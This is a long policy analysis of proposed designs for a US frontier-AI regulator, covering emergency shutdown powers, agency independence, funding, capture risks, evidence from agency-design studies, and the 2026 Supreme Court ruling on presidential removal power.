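The bill's emergency power has no start-up delay. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The threatened harm must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the bill does not require an incident to have happened first. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

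The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, skipping the usual notice and chance to fix the problem if the danger was too imminent to wait. If the Secretary served one on March 1, 2027, the developer would have until March 11 to request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. If the developer made the request on the last day, the decision would be due by April 10. The provisional order would lapse by April 15 unless a final order replaced it. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding.

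These time limits improve on the Kill Switch Act, whose orders never expire, but the FRONTIER Act gives a company less access to a judge at the start. No court could review a provisional order until a final order followed, except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. A Secretary who let the order lapse after 45 days might never have to defend it in court. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, well within that limit. The bill does reduce this risk by barring the Secretary from issuing another provisional order on the same facts. Anthropic's draft bill avoids the problem by requiring Commerce to go to a judge first. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called that draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reported.

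Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the FRONTIER Act makes its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could try to avoid this limit by citing a lesser security concern.

The government could do much less before a risk becomes imminent. A verifier could recommend a correction and then tell the government that the developer's response was inadequate, but the bill does not directly make rejecting the recommendation an offence. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix such problems early.

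### Why the FRONTIER Act's regulator is civilian but not independent

Commerce is a civilian department, and the bill would put economic officials rather than security officials in charge. But the president can dismiss the Secretary at will, and the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, who would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The chain of command would therefore be as direct as at Homeland Security. The bill also does not require staff from a broad range of fields, although its licensing rules would provide for expert panels on particular risks.

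Some independence would come from the states. State attorneys general could opt in to receive safety reports and sue developers that broke the reporting or verification rules. If the Justice Department ignored a violation to protect a friendly company, California could still sue. However, a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put the state's case on hold, and states could not enforce emergency orders.

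Trahan has been revising the bill since the autumn. Lau and colleagues, summarising Politico's reporting, write that the new version would leave stricter state laws in force, require more incident reports, and add disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September he hoped a combined AI bill would get a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. None of the reported changes would make the Under Secretary independent.

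### A body modelled on FINRA

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required to release a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

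Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan based on the same template and that the White House was reviewing it. The new body would answer to the SEC. The plan stalled in August.

This design's main advantage is expertise. An industry-funded body could pay salaries closer to those at AI companies, and it could borrow their engineers and equipment. Starting with voluntary testing would also let it begin work without waiting for Congress. However, a company could refuse a test during the voluntary stage, when the public might know least about its models. A 30-day check before release would also miss a dangerous model that the company used only internally.

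Industry funding makes a regulator more vulnerable to capture. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare it to the 2008 financial crisis, when credit ratings paid for by the companies selling the securities helped undermine public trust. FINRA tries to limit industry influence by having more public governors than industry ones, but public governors can also have conflicts of interest that change over time.

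SEC supervision would be another safeguard. FINRA generally needs the SEC's approval for its rules, and an AI body could work the same way. But the SEC's staff specialize in securities markets and would struggle to tell whether a test for bioweapons ability was too easy, so they might defer to the body they were supposed to supervise.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wrote to Senate leaders in September asking them to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others also signed the letter. Its proposal would rule out an industry-funded body that wrote its own rules, but might allow one that only ran tests against government standards, provided the tests were mandatory and the evaluators independent.

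### Splitting standards from testing

Nguyen and colleagues accept the FINRA idea as a starting point but would change much of it. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the NSA, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute. Their main proposal is to separate three jobs from the start, each with its own institutions and funding:

- **Standards.** Only money from outside the industry would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean.
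- **Infrastructure.** AI companies would pay for shared testing tools through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. Every evaluator could then use the same tools and compare results.
- **Evaluation.** Public-interest institutions would test the models. RAND, a research organisation with long experience of classified work, might work with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that specialises in civil and political rights.

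The separation would let the industry pay for expensive equipment without buying influence over the pass mark. The industry would still have some influence, since whoever builds a measuring tool affects what it can measure. Nguyen and colleagues also do not say who would provide the neutral funding for standards.

Companies currently decide what evaluators can see, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. The proposal would combine funding and access in a single multiyear commitment covering both internal and released models. This would prevent a company unhappy with a finding from quietly withdrawing access to its next model while still funding the body and claiming credit for its support.

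Nguyen and colleagues would also decide how to handle classified findings before any appear, because a body that tests every company's unreleased models will discover dangerous abilities and attract foreign spies. A small group with security clearances within the intelligence community would share information about threats to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests. The public would see ratings, the company would receive confidential findings, and only people with clearances would see the details of the most dangerous abilities. Nguyen and colleagues want these levels fixed in advance because security classifications tend to expand when nobody has defined their limits.

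The proposal also includes scholarships, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules so that evaluators do not treat the job as a step towards working for an AI company. Allied governments and public-interest groups would have reserved seats, and assessments of privacy and other rights would have protected funding. The proposal includes a broader range of disciplines than any of the other main proposals.

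But the body would have little power of its own. It would get access to models through agreements, and Nguyen and colleagues give no one the authority to subpoena a company that breaks an agreement or to stop a model that fails a test. They argue that the choice of institutional form "was never the hard part". That may be true of testing, but it is much less convincing for emergency orders, because someone needs the legal authority to issue them.

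### Rasser's review agency

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes that Congress create both an independent evaluator and the legal power to act on its findings. Martijn Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on technology and national security, bases his argument on the government's abrupt order against Anthropic in June. In his view, officials need the legal power so they don't resort to unsuitable laws, and the evaluator so they don't act on claims that nobody has checked.

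The agency would take over CAISI as its technical core. Its leaders would serve fixed, staggered terms, so a president ordinarily couldn't replace them all at once. It would review each frontier model for 30 days before release, with outside evaluators checking the results. If a credible and acute threat appeared, it would have 72 hours for an emergency review and could then issue a temporary order. The agency would have to issue a written determination within 30 days, or the order would lapse. Courts could review the result.

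The remedy would depend on what the agency found:

- For a narrow way around a model's safeguards, the developer would fix the flaw and monitor for misuse.
- If the model gave moderate help to people with harmful aims, the developer could release it with narrower access and better logging.
- A highly dangerous ability behind weak safeguards would lead to temporary restrictions until the developer strengthened them.
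- An acute threat to national security would bring an emergency order and a classified review.

Developers test their own models for months, so a 72-hour review sounds implausibly short. Rasser replies that the agency would only be checking a specific claim against what it had learned from the earlier 30-day review. This works well for a reported weakness in a released model, but would work less well for an internal model the agency had never examined, or for a problem that emerged from many AI agents working together. Rasser also points to CAISI's more than 40 completed evaluations. They show that the government can test frontier models, but not that it can do so in three days.

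The results of a 30-day review would also soon be out of date. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a certificate issued at one moment quickly loses its value because developers keep changing their models, so they would instead certify a company's safety processes and its continuous monitoring. Rasser's agency could use both methods, but it would then need authority over how companies operate between releases.

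Rasser responds to concerns about capture by arguing that the existing system is already captured. The June order followed a private report from Amazon, an Anthropic competitor, to a cabinet secretary, and no outsider checked the claim before the government acted. Besides having fixed terms, the agency would publish its findings, use several competing evaluators, limit movement between the agency and industry, and undergo regular audits. Congress would fund it from general taxation rather than industry fees, and would have to reauthorise it periodically.

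These are sensible safeguards, but Rasser goes too far in calling the agency's capture risk "strictly less" than today's. An agency that reviews every release has far more opportunities to favour one company than officials who intervene occasionally. If Amazon or Google captured the agency, it could delay each of a rival's releases. The stronger argument for the agency is that written findings and court review would make favouritism easier to detect.

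Companies might also object to losing a month on each release. Rasser expects most of the review to run alongside the developers' own testing and says a predictable delay costs less than a sudden worldwide shutdown. American approval could also help sell models abroad. In Rasser's plan, allied governments would eventually recognise one another's reviews, so companies would not have to repeat similar tests in every country.

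### ControlAI's independent commission

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from the advocacy group ControlAI, goes further than Rasser. It proposes an AI Security Institute outside the Department of Commerce, led by commissioners with staggered terms. The president would nominate the commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, with roughly equal numbers from the two parties. Of the main proposals, this one most resembles a traditional American independent commission such as the SEC.

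Developers would need a licence from the institute to train a model using more than 10^25 operations, one-tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, or to build applications on licensed models. Data centres capable of more than 10^17 operations a second would also need a licence. That threshold is so low that about 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach it, and a centre at that level would take more than three years to perform 10^25 operations. The institute would therefore supervise many businesses that could not train a frontier model by themselves.

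It would also ban AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, and AI systems that improve other AI systems. Trahan's revised bill would only require companies to disclose and audit the use of AI to improve AI. Such bans would require far more power to define terms than the other proposals, since someone would have to decide when ordinary programming assistance became AI improving AI.

An AI Security Board staffed by experts would set the thresholds and could order shutdowns. ControlAI does not say how board members would be appointed, how long they would serve or whether the commissioners could overrule them. The proposal therefore protects the commissioners' independence more than the board's, although the board would have the strongest power.

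The institute could charge fees to the companies it regulates, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does, but Rasser rejects industry fees. Fees make it harder for politicians to punish a regulator by cutting its budget, but the regulator may come to depend on the companies' goodwill. Compulsory fees are safer than the old credit-rating arrangement because a developer cannot switch to a more lenient regulator. With only a few large companies paying, however, each could have considerable influence over the fees Congress agreed to.

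### The Energy Department and a new AI department

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would start with testing and leave the choice of a permanent regulator until later. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a mandatory evaluation programme, and companies that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The programme is meant to give Congress empirical data for future oversight, according to the bill's text in ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

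*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by MIRI, a research institute that warns about superintelligence, explains that the bill would give Congress a plan for permanent regulation within 360 days. The plan could include licensing or a new agency. The temporary regulator would be the Energy Department, a civilian department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Using it would avoid the need to build new laboratories, and its tests might show Congress what kind of regulator is needed. But the department would also have an advantage if it sought to become the permanent regulator. The bill has not moved since the Senate referred it to committee in September 2025.

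In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced two bills to create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. They are the closest thing in Congress to a bill for an expert commission. The department's secretary would adjust the coverage threshold every year, starting from 10^25 operations in the House version, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

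The House bill would pause advanced AI development until the department is fully staffed and has issued the required safety rules. Companies would therefore bear the risk of delay in setting up the department, whereas the public would bear it under the other proposals, which would let companies continue while the regulator got ready. A president could prolong the House bill's pause by leaving posts empty.

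### The designs compared

All the main proposals mix civilian and security elements. Rasser's agency would borrow staff from the NSA and have its own classified computing facilities. Nguyen and colleagues would include intelligence officials and civil-rights specialists in the same testing system. ControlAI advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, partly because the law limits their dealings with Americans, but it accepts that Congress might choose Homeland Security or Energy. In several of these designs, security agencies would supply expertise but would not make the final decision.

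| Design | Main powers | Appointment and dismissal | Funding | Disciplines | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security redefines coverage each year, writes rules, issues subpoenas and orders shutdowns after an incident | President appoints the Secretary with Senate consent and can dismiss at will | Congress | Security, with advice from Commerce and intelligence | Secretary; D.C. Circuit |
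| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary raises thresholds, writes rules and licenses verifiers; Commerce Secretary issues emergency orders; no subpoenas | Secretary appoints the Under Secretary; no fixed term or limit on dismissal | Congress and a registration fee; developers hire verifiers | Expert panels on particular risks | Commerce hearing; after a final order, federal district court, then D.C. Circuit |
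| FINRA-style body | Tests models before release; testing later becomes compulsory | Undecided; FINRA's board has more public than industry governors | Industry | Cyber, biological and deception testing | Undecided |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Separate bodies set standards and test models; no power to compel or stop | Not specified; seats for allies and public-interest groups | Neutral money for standards, industry money for testing tools | Security, measurement, engineering and civil rights | Not specified |
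| Rasser | 30-day reviews, 72-hour emergency reviews and graded remedies | Fixed, staggered terms; appointing official not specified | Congress, with no industry fees | Mainly technical and security | Federal courts |
| ControlAI | Licenses training, data centres and applications; bans some abilities; orders shutdowns | President nominates and Senate confirms commissioners for staggered terms; dismissal not specified | Industry fees | AI safety and security, with scientific advisers | Not specified |

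## What theories and statistical studies of agency design predict

Americans have argued since at least the 1880s about how closely a president should control federal agencies. Scholars have developed that argument into theories of how agencies behave, and a few have tested those theories on large numbers of programmes and regulators. None of those regulators dealt with frontier AI, but they faced many of the same pressures.

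### The case for a security agency

Suppose an intelligence service intercepts messages showing that a foreign group has stolen a model's weights and plans to use them against hospitals. A security department already has officials cleared to read the intercept, an operations centre staffed all night, and secure rooms for comparing the intercept with the developer's records. A new civilian commission would have to acquire all of these, and until it did, intelligence officials would decide how much to tell it.

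A security department also has direct access to an elected leader. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush put Tom Ridge in charge of a White House homeland security office. According to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, the administration argued that Ridge, who met the president three or more times a day, could respond to terrorism more efficiently by bypassing bureaucracy and Congress. The budget director, Mitch Daniels, said that if Ridge had to answer to Congress directly, "a committee of 535 people" would be running the war on terrorism.

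There is also a democratic argument for direct presidential control. Voters who dislike a president's handling of AI can vote against the president's party, but they cannot vote out a commissioner. *The Unaccountability Trap in Government*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that policymaking bodies built to get around the democratic process make citizens and politicians passive.

Congress could give some of these advantages to another body. Staff at a civilian regulator can hold security clearances, and Rasser's proposed agency would borrow people from the NSA. The direct line is harder to copy because it depends on the president's power to give orders. In the arrangement Daniels defended, it allowed faster action, but accountability was weaker because Congress had little control over the official in charge.

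### The case for an independent body

The best-known argument for independence comes from monetary policy. A government that has promised low inflation may be tempted to stimulate the economy anyway. Businesses and workers expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, so the country gets inflation without extra jobs. Letting an independent central bank set interest rates makes the promise believable. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016) describes how scholars extended this idea, called credible commitment, to other regulators. For instance, politicians may use price caps to win votes, and investors who foresee this stay away.

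A government might promise to block any AI model that fails a safety test. If a popular company's model failed shortly before an election, ministers would be tempted to approve it anyway, and developers who expected leniency would have less reason to spend money on safety. Commissioners whose terms outlasted the election would have less to gain from approving it. But if the commission's test blocked harmless models, voters might have to wait years for new commissioners to change the test.

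An inspector who finds a serious flaw in a model the president has praised can report it more safely if the president cannot dismiss the head of the agency.

A civilian regulator could also publish its reasons more easily, which would let courts and outside experts check them. Having to explain a decision may improve it, because psychologists have found that people who expect to justify their judgments process information more carefully. A security agency could publish reasons too, but it would more often have to withhold the facts behind them.

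The main danger of independence is that fewer politicians oversee the agency. Officials may cut corners, investigate complaints superficially, or pursue policies the legislature never wanted, which scholars call bureaucratic drift.

### Why agencies neglect secondary duties

Legislatures delegate work because they lack the time and expertise to do it. But the agency then knows more than the legislature about how well it is doing the work. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, uses this gap in knowledge to explain why agencies perform some of their duties badly. Congress can use hearings, budgets and changes to an agency's powers to reward or punish only what it can observe. An agency with several goals therefore puts more effort into the ones that are easy to measure. It is most likely to neglect a goal that is hard to measure and interferes with its other goals.

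This neglect can occur even if officials share Congress's aims and no industry has captured them, because Congress cannot be sure of their motives and has to judge them by what it can measure. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, must be cautious enough to keep unsafe drugs off the market and fast enough to give patients prompt access to good ones.

If the Department of Homeland Security regulated AI, it could count the intrusions it investigated and the attacks it stopped. It would have much more trouble measuring whether hiring software built on a frontier model discriminated against older applicants, and work on that problem would come out of the same budget. Biber's theory predicts that the department would neglect discrimination even if the statute listed it as a duty. But an independent regulator could neglect it too if Congress judged the regulator mainly by how many models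 it reviewed on time. Hiring civil rights lawyers would help the regulator notice discrimination but give it little more reason to act.

Congress can deal with an agency's conflicting goals in several ways. It can split the goals between agencies, as it eventually did with the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It can let a second agency comment on the first one's decisions, as the Kill Switch Act would by requiring Homeland Security to consult Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Or it can give the second agency a binding say. Under the Endangered Species Act, other federal agencies must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service to ensure that their projects do not cause extinctions, and private groups can sue to enforce the result. An AI law could require the health department's consent before a shutdown that affected hospitals. Biber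 warns that stronger checks of this kind bring more litigation and other burdens, and in an emergency they would also delay action.

### What happened to the Coast Guard

*Crisis Bureaucracy* (Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast, 2006) examines the creation of the Department of Homeland Security, where a security mission competed with other duties. The department absorbed 22 agencies, many of which had older responsibilities unrelated to terrorism. The White House gave these agencies new security work but insisted that the reorganisation should not require more money overall. According to the paper, this all but forced the agencies to take resources from their older duties.

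Cohen and colleagues also argue that the White House partly wanted this result. The administration pressed for the largest possible department even though some of its aides had identified security risks in the merger. It was also willing to consider adding the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration. Cohen and colleagues admit they cannot establish how far the president and his advisers planned to weaken domestic regulation.

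The most dramatic figures are for the Coast Guard, which became the department's largest bureau. *Running Aground* (Cuéllar, 2007) reports that after September 11 the hours its boats and aircraft spent on marine safety fell by 43%, and those spent on environmental protection by 64%. The Coast Guard's annual spending on environmental protection fell from more than $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million in 2005.

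However, most of the fall in hours came before the Coast Guard had finished moving to Homeland Security. *Where to Place the U.S. Coast Guard for Success*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says port security rose from under 2% of the service's activity before the attacks to 56% by the first week of October 2001. Congress did not create the department until more than a year later, so the attacks must have caused the initial shift. Cuéllar argues that the move then made the new priorities permanent, because the department's leaders knew the public would judge them mainly on terrorism. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what the Coast Guard would have done if it had stayed in the Transportation Department.

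Some non-security work did not suffer. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Coast Guard: Challenges during the Transition to the Department of Homeland Security* that search and rescue had stayed at essentially the same level, while fisheries enforcement and drug interdiction had dropped sharply. Biber's theory explains part of this. A failed rescue is obvious immediately, whereas illegal fishing is hard to see. The Coast Guard measured its success in fisheries by the share of boarded boats that were obeying the rules, so it could board fewer boats and still report a good result. The theory explains the fall in drug interdiction less well, since drug seizures are easy to count.

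GAO's *Coast Guard* (2026) describes a more recent trade-off. When migration by sea rose to its highest level in more than 30 years, the Coast Guard diverted ships and aircraft from other missions, which suffered. These included drug interdiction, also an enforcement mission, so an AI office inside Homeland Security could lose staff to a border emergency even if the department's leaders considered AI a serious security threat.

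### Overlapping agencies

Congress can guard against neglect by giving several agencies authority over the same problem. Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, give the example of an offshore oil rig. If the bureau that regulates drilling fails to enforce its safety standards, a Coast Guard inspection may still catch the violation. They also cite legal scholar Jacob Gersen's 2006 argument that overlapping jurisdiction can produce useful competition between agencies. And companies find it more expensive to capture several agencies than one.

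Overlap can also lead each agency to leave the work to the other. Freeman and Rossi cite Jason Marisam, who considers this the most common result when Congress gives two agencies the same job. Even if both act, they may issue conflicting instructions or hold different parts of the evidence. For instance, CISA might receive a report of an AI agent behaving strangely while Commerce holds test results that explain why.

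Freeman and Rossi argue that merging agencies can create as many problems as it solves, and they recommend better coordination through consultation, written agreements and joint rules. Some laws go further and require one agency to get another's consent before acting.

Overlap between agencies seems more useful for finding dangers than for stopping models. Suppose two agencies each fail to notice 20% of dangerous models, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they would miss only 4%. But if each also wrongly stopped 5% of safe models, and either could issue an order, together they would stop almost 10% of safe models. Congress could avoid this by letting both agencies investigate but giving only one the power to stop a model. A second investigator would help less if both agencies relied on the same company's reports, because they would then tend to make the same mistakes.

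### Capture by companies and by politicians

Companies try to influence regulators when enforcement is expensive for them. Cuéllar describes how the cruise industry, whose ships can each produce hundreds of thousands of gallons of waste a day, made extensive political contributions and tried to limit the Coast Guard's enforcement. A frontier AI regulator would oversee far fewer companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, so each would matter a great deal to the regulator.

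Politicians can also weaken a regulator without openly changing its rules. They can cut its budget, put it under officials with other priorities, or give it more work without more money. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, lawmakers pressed the federal firearms bureau to take on more criminal gun cases without matching resources. Its inspection rate for licensed gun dealers fell from 54.7% in 1969 to 4.8% in 1998. Protecting the bureau's director from dismissal would not have prevented this, because Congress controlled the workload and the budget.

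Independence protects against only some kinds of capture. A company seeking a favour from Homeland Security might need to persuade only the president, whereas at a commission it would have to persuade a majority of the members. But even commissioners who don't fear the president may favour the industry because they hope to work in it later.

### An illustration of when an agency would stop a model

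A small model shows how different incentives could lead two agencies to opposite decisions about the same evidence. Its numbers are invented.

Let *p* be the probability that an AI system is dangerous. Stopping a safe system costs *C*, and letting a dangerous one run causes harm *H*. Officials may also fear the blame for a missed disaster, so they multiply that harm by *w*. For them, the expected cost of letting the system run is *pwH*, and the expected cost of stopping it is (1 − *p*)*C*. They stop the system if *pwH* is larger, which happens when

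*p* > *C* / (*C* + *wH*).

Suppose a needless stop costs $1 billion and a disaster costs $10 billion. An agency that gives each dollar of these costs equal weight (*w* = 1) stops any system with more than a 9.1% chance of being dangerous. If fear of blame makes the agency count a missed disaster ten times as much (*w* = 10), the threshold falls to 1.0%, and the agency will accept 100 needless stops to prevent one disaster. If the agency instead counts the industry's cost from a needless stop five times over (with *w* = 1), it stops a system only when the chance of danger exceeds 33%.

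Suppose each agency receives warnings about 100 AI systems, five of which are dangerous, and cannot tell which five. Then suppose each agency gets a test that flags four of the five dangerous systems but also ten of the 95 safe ones. A flagged system has a 29% chance of being dangerous, and an unflagged one has a 1.2% chance. The table shows the total loss to society, counting each needless stop at $1 billion and each disaster at $10 billion.

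| Agency | Threshold | Loss without the test | Loss with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes costs at face value | 9.1% | $50 billion | $20 billion |
| Counts a missed disaster ten times over | 1.0% | $95 billion | $95 billion |
| Counts industry's costs five times over | 33% | $50 billion | $50 billion |

The test helps only the agency that weighs losses without bias. The agency that fears blame still stops every system, because its threshold for stopping one is so low that even unflagged systems exceed it. The agency that favours industry sets its threshold so high that it still stops none, including those the test flags. Better testing may therefore achieve little if the officials who receive the results have badly skewed incentives.

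An agency's legal form does not determine its threshold, so a security agency would not necessarily have the 1.0% threshold, or a civilian one the 33% threshold. A Homeland Security secretary would fear blame for an attack, but might also serve a president who wanted the AI industry to grow quickly. Any regulator that the public held responsible for AI disasters would have reason to be cautious. Officials may also fear blame for needless stops, especially if millions of people lose a tool they use every day.

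The model leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- Officials would have to estimate *p*, and a security agency with access to foreign intelligence might estimate it better.
- An agency could slow a model down, restrict some users or wait a day for more evidence.
- A stop might not prevent the harm if copies of the model were running elsewhere.
- Developers that expected needless stops might report fewer problems, which would make the evidence worse.
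- An official who stopped a model to punish its developer would not be weighing the danger at all.

### Political appointees and federal programmes

The best-known American statistics on political control concern the people who run federal programmes. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007) compared programmes run by political appointees with those run by career civil servants, adjusting for differences such as programme type and budget. It used scores from 0 to 100 that the Bush White House's budget office had given to 614 programmes. Results made up half of each score, and purpose, planning and management made up the rest.

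Programmes run by appointees scored five to six points lower than those run by career managers. For a programme near the bottom, that is roughly the gap between the 5th and 10th percentiles. The appointees had more experience in private business, but this made no measurable difference to the scores. Programmes whose managers had experience in the same bureau scored four to six points higher. Career managers had held their posts for 38 months on average, compared with 20 for Senate-confirmed appointees.

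The type of appointee also matters. In later research, Gallo and Lewis estimated that programmes run by people from the president's campaign or party scored about seven points lower (summarised in Vanderbilt University, 2019).

Lewis's results on independence are more directly relevant to AI. Programmes whose heads served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others, about twice the gap between appointees and career managers. Commissions scored only one to three points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. A secure term may therefore matter more than having several people in charge. But only 3% of the observations involved commissions, so the data cannot rule out a large benefit from them.

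Some findings favour political control. Managers who had worked in Congress or the White House did better at giving a programme a clear purpose and design, which would be useful in a new regulator. The Secret Service's protective intelligence programme, inside Homeland Security, was among the highest scoring, so a security department can run a programme very well. The gap between appointees and career managers was no longer statistically significant when Lewis adjusted for other factors and used broad grades such as "effective" and "adequate" instead of numerical scores.

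Lewis also found that programmes created under divided government scored about four points lower, perhaps because opponents had won features that made the programmes less effective. An AI law passed in 2027 would have to satisfy a Democratic Congress and a Republican president, so either type of regulator could have the same problem.

### Competition authorities in 30 countries

*Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* comes closer to comparing regulators with one another. It covers competition authorities, which investigate cartels and mergers, in 30 mostly wealthy countries from 2005 to 2014. It measures independence by combining legal features such as the length of terms and the grounds for dismissal. It measures quality by a rating of up to five stars from *Global Competition Review*, a trade publication that surveys lawyers, economists and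 others who deal with the authorities.

Across 315 annual observations, authorities with more legal independence received better ratings. The relationship held after adjusting for staff numbers, legal powers and the general effectiveness of each country's government. But there were large exceptions. Germany's Federal Cartel Office had relatively little formal independence but earned up to five stars. Mexico's competition commission had the highest independence score after a 2013 reform but received only three.

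Authorities with more staff and broader powers also did better, which suggests that an independent AI evaluator may do poorly if it cannot compel companies to cooperate. The proportion of staff who worked on competition made no detectable difference. This is mild evidence against the worry that covering several fields lowers the quality of a regulator's work.

Greater formal accountability to politicians did not improve the ratings, and in most versions of the analysis it was associated with lower ones. But the study measured accountability mainly by routine duties, such as submitting annual plans, budgets and reports. It did not test whether publishing reasons for individual decisions or facing review by a judge improves a regulator's work.

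The study also left out authorities inside government ministries, including the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division. It compares more independent regulators with less independent ones, so it cannot show how either kind compares with a department such as Homeland Security.

### Why these results do not transfer cleanly to AI

Lewis's scores measured how well officials ran a programme in normal conditions, not how they handled an emergency. Fewer than 7% of the programmes were regulatory, and many of the others gave out grants or paid for research. Political bias may also have affected the scores, since a Republican White House scored programmes created under Democratic presidents about 3.5 points lower.

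Competition authorities resemble an AI regulator more closely because they investigate powerful companies. But they can usually spend months on a case, and they rely on legal and economic methods developed over decades. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in 2025 that experts still disagreed about which properties make a model dangerous and how to measure them, and that the government lacked technical expertise. The Hugging Face break-in has since shown that some of the dangers are real, but they are still hard to measure.

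Ball and Ramakrishnan believe regulation should first reduce this uncertainty. If they are right, access to models and company records should come before the choice of who can order a shutdown. The threshold model supports this only in part, because officials also need incentives to use the evidence well.

The rarity of disasters would also make an AI regulator hard to judge. A competition authority handles enough cases for lawyers and economists to form an opinion of its work. An AI regulator might face one true emergency in ten years. If it ordered the model stopped in time, nobody could be certain that a disaster would otherwise have followed, so critics and supporters could still disagree about whether the order was needless or had saved thousands of lives.

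Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, point out that the case for independent regulators assumes that the law makes the regulator independent in practice, that this independence changes its decisions, and that the changed decisions lead to better outcomes. The first assumption would fail if a president ignored a commissioner's fixed term.

Lewis's findings about experience are the most likely to apply to AI. Officials need time to learn how frontier companies work and whose claims to trust, although their technical knowledge will go out of date faster than in most fields. Congress could gain some of the benefit of experience without creating a commission by giving the director of CAISI a term of several years and encouraging promotion from within. A fixed term would help much less if the president could still dismiss the director at will.

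## What US law allows on independence, definitions and court review

Since June 2026, the US president has almost certainly been able to dismiss the head of nearly any agency that makes and enforces rules for private companies, regardless of the term Congress has set. This removes most of the legal difference in presidential control between a new AI commission and Homeland Security. Congress has more freedom in deciding the regulator's powers. It can let the regulator redefine what it covers, demand documents on slight suspicion and keep much of what it learns secret.

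### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

For ninety years, independent agencies relied on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), without citing inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the causes the statute required. The Supreme Court ruled against Roosevelt, reasoning that the commission's work was mainly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", so Congress could limit the president's power to dismiss its members. Congress gave similar protection to members of dozens of other boards.

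President Donald Trump challenged this arrangement in early 2025. An executive order of February 18 required independent agencies to submit significant draft rules for White House review, as cabinet departments already did. It also let the White House budget director adjust the agencies' spending and made the legal opinions of the president and the Attorney General binding on their staff. The order exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. In March, Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

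In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on June 29, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so officials who exercise it must answer to the president, who must be able to dismiss them. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies, and the Court held that all three are executive work. The three dissenters replied that the Constitution never mentions removal and that the ruling unsettles more than a century of practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

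Licensing a model or ordering it stopped would almost certainly count as executive work too. A president could therefore dismiss the leaders of Rasser's review agency and all of ControlAI's proposed commissioners at once, despite the commissioners' staggered terms.

Congress could still write a clause protecting the regulator's leaders from removal by the president, but the Supreme Court might strike it out and leave the rest of the statute in force, as it has in earlier cases. Congress would then have created a powerful regulator under the president's direct control, which it might never have voted for. Taking the powers back would require a new law, which the president could veto. Congress could provide that the power to stop models lapses if a court strikes out the clause, but that might leave nobody with clear authority in an emergency.

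### What protection survives

The Federal Reserve kept its protection in *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four. The Court left Governor Lisa Cook in office while her lawsuit continues. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the administration had not given her a chance to argue her case. The Court treats the Federal Reserve as a special case because the Fed follows the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which early presidents did not fully control, and an AI regulator has no comparable history.

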